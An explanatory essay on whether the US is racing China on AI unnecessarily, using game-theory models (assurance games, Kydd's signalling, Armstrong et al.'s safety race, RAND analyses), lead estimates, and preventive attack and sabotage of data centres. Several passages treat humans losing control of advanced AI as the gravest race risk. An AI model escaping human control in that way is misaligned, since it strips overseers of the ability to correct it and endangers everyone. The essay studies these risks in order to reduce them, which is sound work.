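# The costs of racing a rival that would have accepted AI restraint

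## What it means to race a rival that would have accepted restraint

In an artificial intelligence (AI) race, a state develops AI to get or stay ahead of a rival, and declines limits on the technology for that reason. Restraint means limits that both sides keep, such as slower development, required testing, a cap on computing power, or a pause. The United States and China are the main case.

People who favour racing usually argue that the rival would ignore any limits. Many of them grant that limits would be sensible in principle, but they expect that a state which slowed down would only lose its lead, meaning the time (usually given in months) by which its best AI systems are ahead. The costs of racing are necessary to avoid falling behind if they are right about the rival, but some of those costs are unnecessary if the rival would have held back too.

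### Willing rivals

A willing rival is one that would keep to restraint if the other side did. Such rivals differ in what it would take to get them to agree. Some would accept limits as soon as they received a serious proposal, since a government may fear accidents or unrest from advanced AI whatever its competitor does. Others would match the other side's restraint for as long as they could see it, but would not go first. Two matching rivals can race for years even though both would prefer not to, a pattern that game theorists study as the assurance game. The most demanding rivals would accept limits only if each side could check that the other complies, for example by sending inspectors to data centres.

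A rival that insists on verification is easy to misjudge, because refusing a deal that nobody can check looks from outside like refusing any deal. Two governments could also both be willing to accept restraint and still race, because neither will admit the inspectors the other requires. In that case, a better reading of the rival's intentions would not have prevented the race.

### The security dilemma and the spiral

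No higher authority can enforce promises between states, so each looks after its own safety. The steps one state takes to protect itself can make another feel less safe and respond in kind, which leaves both worse off. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can arise even when neither state is an aggressor.

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, added a psychological explanation in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In his spiral model, leaders know that their own weapons are for defence and assume that the rival knows it too. When the rival arms in reply, they conclude that it plans to attack, because a country with nothing to fear would have no other reason to arm. The rival's leaders reason the same way, and each round of arming confirms both sides' suspicions.

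Export controls on advanced chips could feed such a spiral. American officials may see them as a way to keep computing power from the Chinese army, while Chinese officials may see them as an attempt to hold back China's whole economy. China may then start a national programme to make the chips at home, which American officials may take as proof that China is racing.

Jervis contrasted the spiral model with a deterrence model, in which the rival really is an aggressor and treats every concession as weakness. Firmness prevents war in the deterrence model but helps to cause it in the spiral model. A rival's military build-up fits both, so it can take leaders a long time to find out which situation they are in. AI makes the two situations even harder to tell apart because the same chips and models serve business, defence and attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence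 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles.

### Avoidable cost

Suppose the rival is in fact willing. The avoidable cost of racing is then a difference:

avoidable cost = cost if the state races − cost if both sides keep restraint

Restraint has drawbacks too, including inspections, delayed benefits and the chance that someone cheats. Much of the harm that people blame on the race would also have happened without it. American developers compete with one another for customers whatever China does. Washington and Beijing quarrelled over trade and Taiwan before either cared much about AI, and the United States would probably want to keep some technology from the Chinese military under almost any agreement. Every claim about the cost of mistaken racing therefore has to account for how much of that cost would have arisen anyway from commercial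 competition, ordinary rivalry or real security needs.

Suppose a developer would test a new model for twelve weeks if it had no competitors, six if it competed only with domestic companies, and four in the US–China race. Under a US–China cap on computing power that didn't regulate testing, domestic competition would still have cut testing to six weeks, so the avoidable loss is two weeks. Under an agreement that required ten weeks of testing, the avoidable loss is six weeks, because the rule would also have kept domestic competition from cutting testing below ten. The size of the avoidable loss therefore depends on which restraint the two sides would have agreed to, and a writer who doesn't specify it can arrive at very different numbers.

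An avoidable cost does not prove that the decision to race was foolish at the time, because leaders cannot directly observe whether a rival would accept restraint. If *p* is the chance that it would, *A* is the avoidable cost of racing, and *B* is the loss from offering restraint to a rival that then exploits it, then on a simple reckoning the offer is worth making when *pA* > (1 − *p*)*B*. If leaders put *p* at 30%, *A* has to be more than about 2.3 times *B*. Verification reduces *B*, since a state that can detect cheating early loses less to it.

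Writers on the subject suspect that racing causes several harms. Developers in a hurry may test their models less. Governments that expect a refusal may never propose agreements that the rival would have signed. Hostility may grow until the rival is no longer willing to accept restraint. Scientists in the two countries may stop working together, including on safety. Dangerous capabilities may spread to third parties as the trailing side copies models and publishes its own. Chip controls and duplicated investment may waste money on both sides. A state that fears permanent inferiority may launch a preventive attack to stop its rival from growing stronger. The race may also raise the chance of a war over Taiwan, whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

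### Who builds frontier AI, and how far ahead the United States is

Companies rather than government ministries build the most capable models in both the United States and China. The American leaders are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, compares three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. The Chinese companies include large technology groups such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. It also reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Estimates of the American lead in computing power differ. 80,000 Hours puts American computing power for AI at roughly 16 times China's, while Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's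 *America and China*, puts total American computing capacity at about seven times China's.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that from 2023 to about the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American and Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

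Epoch AI has a related figure for 2026, which compares open-weight models with closed ones. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run and change the models, while closed models stay on the developer's servers. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The average delay was four months. It was six months under a stricter rule, which required the open-weight model's estimated score to exceed that of the older closed model.

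Epoch's figure compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. The strongest open-weight models in the data are Chinese, but Alibaba keeps some of its best weights private and American companies publish some of theirs. Epoch says the figure may understate the gap between open and closed models for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and closed developers do not always release their strongest systems.

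In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only hacking. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did about as well on 70 short tasks as American models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against a company network, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI warns against using these results to infer anything about abilities other than hacking.

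AISI adds that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in hacking skill that two closed American models made in April 2026. Any lead measured in months gives the age of the American model that a Chinese one has just matched, but not how long the newest American model will stay out of reach. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how large the remaining gap can be. In the joint tests, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, got on average to step 17 of a 32-step attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

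The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests general ability. It judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model about six months older (CAISI, 2026), and had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The newsletter Interconnects objects that CAISI and Epoch both test models in simple, standard set-ups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

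Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, called the performance gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). The two sources conflict partly because they use different units. Epoch's four-month delay corresponds to 8 points on an index where the best models then scored about 159, which looks small as a percentage. But they also disagree about who has led. Stanford found that the two countries have traded first place several times since early 2025, while Epoch found that China has never held it. The government tests support Epoch's finding. The best-supported estimate is a lead of about half a year in released models, and most others fall between four and nine months. The lead may be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown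 on distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs) could push it to nine months.

These months matter because American advocates of a slowdown treat them as the limit on how much the US can slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, since beyond that Chinese projects would pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be for a slowdown and found that nobody had a clear answer. She argues that fear of losing is more of an obstacle than any measured gap, and that people who have that fear pick out the evidence that confirms it, which is close to what Jervis described.

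ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not closely follow American work by copying methods and learning from released models. If that is right, an American slowdown would slow China somewhat, whether or not Beijing was willing. Some of the costs of racing would then be avoidable without any agreement, and misjudging Beijing's willingness to accept restraint would have less effect on them.

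### The case against racing, and the doubt that there is a race

Rendall and colleagues have recently argued against racing to build artificial general intelligence, which would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent humans, and the superintelligence that might soon follow. They see three risks in such a race. The United States could lose. The race could cause a war, by speeding up the automation of military decisions and by leaving both sides unsure who is stronger and afraid that the balance of power is about to shift. Or humans could lose control of the systems, which Rendall and colleagues consider the gravest danger and the only new one. Building such a system without regard to safety is quicker than building a safe one, so a race takes time and money away from safety research, encourages secrecy and favours the least careful competitor.

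The best-known argument on the other side is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 claim that a healthy lead is itself a safety measure, because the leader can use part of it to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack before the lead became decisive, and that Washington, once ahead, would choose to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would make that choice.

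The race accounts for the three risks to different degrees. If both sides stopped racing, the danger of losing would largely disappear, but the danger of war would only partly disappear, since fears of a conflict over Taiwan exist without an AI race. Loss of control is the hardest risk to apportion. Rendall and colleagues write that market competition, as well as an arms race, might lead programmers to loosen restraints. Their argument rests on theory and on precedents from earlier arms races, so it gives reasons to expect avoidable harm but no estimate of how much.

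It also depends on how one interprets China's intentions. Rendall and colleagues think that Beijing is not obviously racing towards superintelligence, "at any rate in public", but that American talk of a race could push it into one. Even if they are right, this is weaker than evidence that China would accept limits, because a country that is not racing may still refuse them.

Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, reject the whole idea of an arms race. They describe AI as a bundle of methods with thousands of uses, and ask what anyone could be racing towards. They wanted the United States to lead, and to outpace its rivals in military uses, but they thought that "winning" at AI had no clear meaning and that the language of a race made it harder to share data and software on common problems. Their premise that AI would bring only small improvements to existing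 military systems for the foreseeable future now looks weak, because by 2026 government testers were watching models carry out long network attacks on their own. Their question about what the race is towards is harder to dismiss. Superintelligence would be a finishing line if it gave its first owner a decisive and lasting advantage. Aschenbrenner expects that it would, but nobody has shown this. If it would not, a six-month lead is a commercial and military advantage like many others, and a state that forgoes agreements in order to protect that lead may lose much more than it gains.

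## Models of how mistaken racing lowers safety

The assurance game is the simplest model of the choice between restraint and racing. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state and mutual racing 2, while a state that holds back alone gets 0. A willing rival matches what it sees, and an unwilling one always races. The state's payoffs are then:

| | Willing rival | Unwilling rival |
|---|---|---|
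| The state restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| The state races | 2 | 2 |

If *p* is again the chance that the rival is willing, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 2, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. A government that puts *p* at 0.4 expects 1.6 from restraint and 2 from racing, so it should race. If the rival was in fact willing, both states end up with 2 when they could have had 4, even though the decision was sound when the government made it. The government may never learn that the rival was willing, because a willing rival that matches what it sees will race too, and will look exactly like an unwilling one.

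If inspections raised the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1, restraint would be worth offering whenever *p* is above one third, so the government at 0.4 should make the offer. A more dangerous race also lowers the threshold. If the payoff for mutual racing is only 1, and the payoff for holding back alone is still 0, a *p* of one quarter is enough.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this argument about superintelligence. They think racing for it risks a great-power war, loss of control, and a concentration of power that could end democracy in the winning country, so states would need only limited trust in each other to prefer restraint. How much trust they need depends on the size of the danger. In one of the paper's examples, an American government believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20% chance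 China will build it if America doesn't. If the government thinks a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, it will build. It should hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that China will too. If it put the chance of losing control at 50%, it would need to be only 50% sure.

### Testing a rival with a costly first step

In the assurance game above, a government at *p* = 0.4 would expect 2.8 instead of 2 if it learned whether its rival was willing to accept restraint before it chose, because it would restrain itself with a willing rival and race against an unwilling one. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and the book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out how states could learn a rival's willingness from its behaviour.

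In Kydd's model, two states deal with each other twice, the first time over something smaller. Each state knows whether it is willing to cooperate, but not whether the other is. Both kinds of state lose equally if they cooperate and are exploited. But an unwilling state would rather exploit its partner than cooperate, so by cooperating it gives up an opportunity that a willing state doesn't want. If the first step is the right size, a willing state will risk it and an unwilling one will refuse, so each side learns from the first round whether the other is willing.

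Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, restate the model with simple payoffs. A state gets −1 if the other exploits it and 0 if neither cooperates. A willing state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other side, while an unwilling state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting the other side. First-round payoffs are a fraction of second-round payoffs.

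Suppose each state thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is willing to accept restraint. With these payoffs, a first step worth between 40% and 67% of the later stakes distinguishes willing states from unwilling ones, because only a willing state will take it. An unwilling state will sometimes take a smaller step too, so that it can cheat later for more. Even a willing state will refuse a larger step, because the other side would probably exploit it and the loss would be too great.

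Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, argue that no real step is both large enough to convince the other side and safe enough to take. Kydd answers that a suitable step exists however little the two sides trust each other, provided both are willing. The payoffs support this, but the range of suitable sizes narrows quickly as trust falls. At a 10% chance that the other side is willing, the step must be worth between 20% and 25% of the later stakes. At a 5% chance, it must be worth between 10% and 11%, so two governments that distrustful would have to judge its size almost exactly.

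Publishing a few AI safety results is probably too small a step to prove anything. Stopping the largest American training runs for six months could use up most of the American lead, which may be too much to risk on a rival that is probably unwilling to accept restraint. Opening one data centre to foreign inspectors might fall in between, though there is no agreed way to measure such concessions.

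Kydd's result requires willing states to be more ready than unwilling ones to take risks for cooperation, so it could fail if the willing state is weaker or more frightened than its rival. It also requires a second round. If a state could use a few months of the other's restraint to win outright, there would be no small first step to take.

### How a race reduces precautions

Kydd's states choose whether to cooperate, but not how carefully to develop a technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal article 2016) models that second choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's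 safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, and every team gets 0.

A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much a team can gain by skimping on precautions. When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so skimping helps little.

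Each team lowers its safety level until the extra chance of winning no longer makes up for the extra risk of disaster. If *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, that happens at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which each knows everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

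| What each team knows | *e* = 1, µ = 1 | *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | *e* = 1, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Halving the enmity lowers the risk in every row, so misjudging a rival could make AI less safe. Suppose both teams believe that the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster, when it would really be half as bad. They will take the precautions that suit *e* = 1, and the risk will be 67%. With correct judgments, the risk would have been 56% if each team knew only its own capability and 42% if each knew both. The mistake therefore adds 11 percentage points of risk in the first case and 25 in the second, though the size of these increases depends entirely on the numbers chosen for the example.

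A government may feel enmity toward a rival and dread its victory, yet still be right to think that the rival would keep an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams could agree to take more precautions than the race would allow, but they don't model such an agreement. The high risks in their model follow from the assumptions that skimping on safety always makes a team faster, that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead, and that no team can propose a halt.

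### What rivals know about each other's progress

In the table, knowledge is often harmful. When both teams know everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is the gap between their capabilities divided by *e*. If the gap is 0.3 and *e* is 1, the leader's safety level is only 0.3 and it runs a 70% risk of disaster, because any more care would let the other team overtake it. With a gap of 1, it could be completely safe without being overtaken.

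Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, tested how far this depends on the best performer always winning. Their model includes luck and uses a parameter, *m*, for how decisive a small advantage is. If one state's performance is 0.2 better than the other's, it has a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6, and 98% when *m* is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a state gains more by cutting corners on safety, and neither state does so at all when luck decides almost everything.

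Knowing the rival's capability then leads states to compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but to cut precautions sharply in order to win if they turn out to be close. In the main example Emery-Xu and colleagues give, with enmity at 0.9, a race is safer when each state knows the other's capability if *m* is below 6, and when each knows only its own if *m* is above 6. This complicates the case for inspections, which make an agreement easier to keep. If the agreement collapsed after inspections had shown that the two sides were nearly level in a decisive race, each might take fewer precautions than before.

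Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's tests, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. This seems closer to AI, where an accident with the second-best system could also be serious. In such a race, each state gets less protection from its own precautions, so it takes fewer. If both states' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9, states that know neither side's capability take 45% fewer precautions than when only the winner's matter, unless they were already taking the maximum.

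Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples include a race that started from a mistake. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Soviet leaders encouraged this belief, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 of them and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons secret and set off no race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it independently. The cases also concern mistakes about what a rival could do, and the model includes no uncertainty about whether the rival would accept limits.

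### When neither side would choose restraint

A mistake about the rival's willingness matters less if restraint would tempt both sides to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when a race between two countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes this form.

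The country that builds AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If only one of them accelerates, the careful country still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, *c*, which covers loss of control, misuse and war. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country expects to gain, before the shared cost, by accelerating while the other is careful. Take *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, so that this gain is 2. A country's expected payoffs are then:

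| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| It is careful alone | 3 | 1 |

When *c* is 1, accelerating gives a country a higher payoff whatever the other does, so neither would choose restraint on its own. A government that misjudges its rival loses nothing, since it would have raced anyway. Both countries still get 5 instead of 6, but to get 6 they would need penalties for cheating rather than a better understanding of each other. When *c* is 3, a country that expects its rival to be careful does best to be careful too. The race is then an assurance game, and mistrust alone can lower each country's payoff by 3.

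Abraham and colleagues also let the race last for many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. Countries in a prisoner's dilemma can then stay careful if care yields more than accelerating alone in the rounds before AGI arrives. With the numbers above and *c* = 1, it has to yield at least 0.11 more per round if AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving each round, and at least 1 more if the chance is one in two. Restraint is therefore harder to maintain when AGI seems close. Care may not yield more if customers prefer the developer that releases new models fastest. Countries could also deter cheating by threatening to accelerate in response, but only if they could detect the cheating.

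A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If such a disaster is as bad as victory is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once that chance passes 50%. If the disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. The post notes that Amodei and Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, have put the danger at 10% or more.

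How bad it would be to lose to the rival doesn't change that tipping point, but it does change how much trust a state needs before it should pause. Suppose victory is worth 1, a disaster −9 and a mutual pause 0, with a 20% chance of losing control and even odds of winning if both race. If losing to the rival is worth −1, a state should pause when it is more than 44% sure that the other will. If losing is worth −5, it has to be more than 71% sure. Fear of Chinese dominance could therefore keep the United States racing even if both countries would prefer a pause.

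*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China both do best by sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the highest growth. Repeated dealings make the competition worse in Root's model and can help in the model by Abraham and colleagues, but both papers find that cooperation becomes possible when the shared danger is large enough.

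Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries have the same information and see the risks in the same way, a limitation they acknowledge. This assumption excludes the mistake of racing a rival that would have accepted restraint. It also excludes the case where a government underestimates *c* and so mistakes an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma.

### Racing at near-parity

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model about as good as recent American ones, and many Americans called for the country to race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025) drew the opposite conclusion in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot dead. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish has good reason to run against an opponent with ten miles to go. Two runners who start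 level should cancel the race if they can, because each might well die.

A footrace has a fixed prize, whereas a larger lead in AI may bring a larger reward. Goldstein and Salib reply that this strengthens their case, because if each step ahead is worth more than the last, the first steps away from a tie are worth the least, and a tied opponent can match them.

This is compatible with the finding that close rivals take the fewest precautions, because the two models give rivals different options. Goldstein and Salib's runners can agree to cancel the race, and Goldstein and Salib accept that the runners should go as fast as possible if they can't. The states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model have no such choice. Near-parity can therefore make an agreement more valuable and a race without one more dangerous, so racing a willing rival may do the most harm when the two sides are level.

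Close rivals may be unable to reach an agreement. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the trailing state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is moderate. In the related model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, so reaching parity could lead it to start taking risks.

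The American lead of about half a year fits neither footrace well. If AI improves at a steady pace, six months may be close enough to a tie for Goldstein and Salib's argument to apply. If AI begins to speed up its own development, six months could be a long lead, and by their reasoning the leader would have more to gain by continuing to race.

### What the models leave out

None of these models includes both doubt about a rival's willingness to cooperate and a choice of how many precautions to take. Mistrust can stop two willing states from cooperating in Kydd's model, and competitors end up cutting safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Combining the two results makes it reasonable to infer that mistaken racing lowers safety, but no single model here proves it.

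The models also largely leave out companies. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide development, which excludes competition among American developers. The formula Armstrong and colleagues give for teams that know nobody's capability shows why this omission matters. With *e* and µ both at 1, five teams run an 80% risk of disaster. If four of the teams are American and one is Chinese, the risk falls only to 75% when the Chinese team drops out.

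The percentages in these examples are not forecasts, because nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness for the US–China race, and changing the inputs moved the risk in the two-team table from 0% to 67%. The chance that Beijing would accept restraint has to be estimated from what governments have said and done, and from how well earlier governments judged their rivals, because it can't be derived from a model.

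## Why an AI lead can invite a preventive attack

In most of the models above, a state that falls behind loses the race. A real state that is falling behind could attack the leader while it still has a fair chance of winning the war.

War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful division should leave each of them better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fail to agree on one. One of his answers was that states keep their strength and resolve private and have reason to exaggerate them. The other was the commitment problem: a bargain can fail because one side cannot bind itself to keep it. Fearon traced preventive war to this problem, because a rising state may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to the promise once it is strong. Powell (2006) argued that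 the same basic mechanism underlies both preventive war and pre-emptive attack, where a state strikes because it expects the other to strike first.

### A worked example

Suppose a leading and a trailing state have to divide something worth 1 now and 4 later. The winner of a war would take all of it, but fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.3. The trailing state has a 50% chance of winning today, but only a 20% chance once the leader has pulled ahead.

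If the trailing state fights now, it expects half of 5, minus 0.3, which is 2.2. If it waits, the leader might give it all of today's stake, worth 1. Later, the leader will have no reason to give it more than 0.5, because that is all the trailing state could then expect from fighting (0.2 × 4 − 0.3). Peace is therefore worth at most 1.5 to the trailing state, so it attacks. The leader also gets 2.2 from the war, though it would have preferred to give its rival 2.3 and keep 2.7. The trailing state can't accept that offer, because the leader would have to hand over most of the 2.3 later, when it would no longer have a reason to give that much.

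If both sides keep restraint and the trailing state's chance of winning stays at 50%, fighting later would be worth 1.7 to it. The leader therefore has to give it at least 1.7 later, and giving it another 0.5 now brings the total to 2.2. Partial restraint can also be enough, because with these numbers a peaceful bargain exists as long as the trailing state's chance stays at 37.5% or higher.

A more destructive war also removes the motive to attack. If war inflicts losses of 2 on each side, as it might between nuclear powers, attacking now yields only 0.5, and the leader can match that by giving up half of today's stake.

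| | War costs 0.3, leader pulls ahead | War costs 0.3, both keep restraint | War costs 2, leader pulls ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting now | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| The most the trailing state can count on from peace | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1 |

The trailing state in this example isn't unusually aggressive, and neither side misjudges the other's strength. But the arithmetic only shows when a motive for war exists. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is close to explaining why a coin came up heads.

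### From a lead in AI to an attack

AI creates this motive only if leaders expect it to cause a large and lasting shift in power. Advocates of racing often do expect one. Katzke and Futerman take no position on whether superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but they argue that anyone who wants to race for that reason must also accept how the prospect would affect a rival. If superintelligence could disable the rival's nuclear forces, the rival would be about to lose its main protection against attack and would have to act before the system was finished.

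The likely targets would be data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. They think it might hope to keep the war limited, since the United States would not want a full nuclear exchange either. Having non-nuclear options could make a rival more willing to attack, because they seem less likely to provoke massive retaliation.

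On their account, a state could race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rival didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know how close the leader was, or thought it had a good chance of winning. If China didn't understand the stakes, the United States would have much less reason to race. Secrecy would be hard to keep, because a project of this size leaves traces in electricity use, construction and supply chains. And if China expected to win, the race would be close, so the leader would have no spare months for safety work. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead makes AI safer, because a lead long enough for safety work may also frighten the rival into attacking.

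The leader may also have a motive to attack. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that a state that expects to win might still strike to bring its chance of losing close to zero.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposed using this danger to create stability. States would deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. According to Rendall and colleagues, the three men feared that officials would otherwise accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. In the example, sabotage would keep the trailing state's chance near 50%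 by force instead of by agreement.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, considers whether such threats would work. In his chapter, Karl Mueller of RAND notes that vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage. Making American AI that vulnerable would be difficult, because it is large, has a lot of redundancy and belongs mostly to private companies. Retaliation in kind might not deter the trailing state either, because it could be happy to lose its own AI programme if the leader lost a better one.

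### Would leaders believe the threat?

Mueller says a race leads to war only if it gives leaders a new reason to use force and they then decide that force would serve them better than the alternatives. Both conditions depend on what leaders believe about AI, which may differ a good deal from what AI can do.

Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that leaders would launch a preventive attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and many policymakers probably consider it science fiction. China and the United States also both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless, and they cite *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash.

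That could change, and American leaders and companies have given Beijing reasons to take the prospect seriously. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach artificial general intelligence first. Amodei has written of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority". President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mueller advises a leading state not to exaggerate what AI will do for its military power, though he admits that companies trying to attract investors have more influence over such claims than the US government does.

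Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. Mueller's example is Japan, which began a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. These cases show that the risk of terrible losses doesn't always deter leaders who think waiting would be worse. With AI, however, leaders might get clear evidence of the danger very late. Few would risk a war before AI begins to improve itself rapidly, and once it does, they might have only weeks to prepare an attack.

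### Could sabotage work?

An attacker would have many targets, including laboratories, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them. Mueller thinks the size and variety of the American AI industry already make it hard to cripple. Missile strikes heavy enough to cripple it would kill people, and the United States would know who had launched them. A smaller operation would be easier to hide but would probably achieve less.

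Small operations may still be worth trying. Mueller notes that a low chance of success does little to deter an attack that costs almost nothing. In the example with a war cost of 0.3, the trailing state can count on at least 1.7 of the later stake if the balance holds, but only 0.5 if it doesn't. Sabotage with a one-in-ten chance of preserving the balance is worth about 0.12 to the trailing state. It gains by trying if the sabotage costs less than 0.12 and nobody traces it.

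Nuclear powers are unlikely to fight an open war because both sides would lose so much. The prospect of those losses does much less to prevent covert sabotage, which is the more plausible danger. Sabotage could still lead to war if the victim identified the attacker and felt obliged to respond. Mueller warns that small wars can turn into big ones, and he thinks better methods of tracing attacks are clearly worth having.

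Burdette, Mueller and two RAND colleagues are similarly cautious in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025). Critics of mutual sabotage doubt that it would stop a determined leader. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their 2025 reply to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. If the critics are right, threats of sabotage offer a trailing state little protection. It might have to choose between accepting its position and attacking on a much larger scale.

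### Does espionage keep the lead short?

A trailing state that can steal the leader's work has less need to attack. Spies passed key information from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, and AI models may be easier to copy than bombs. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who also contributed to the work by Kreps and colleagues, expects other states to stay close behind the United States because the leading companies are not ready to stop skilled government hackers.

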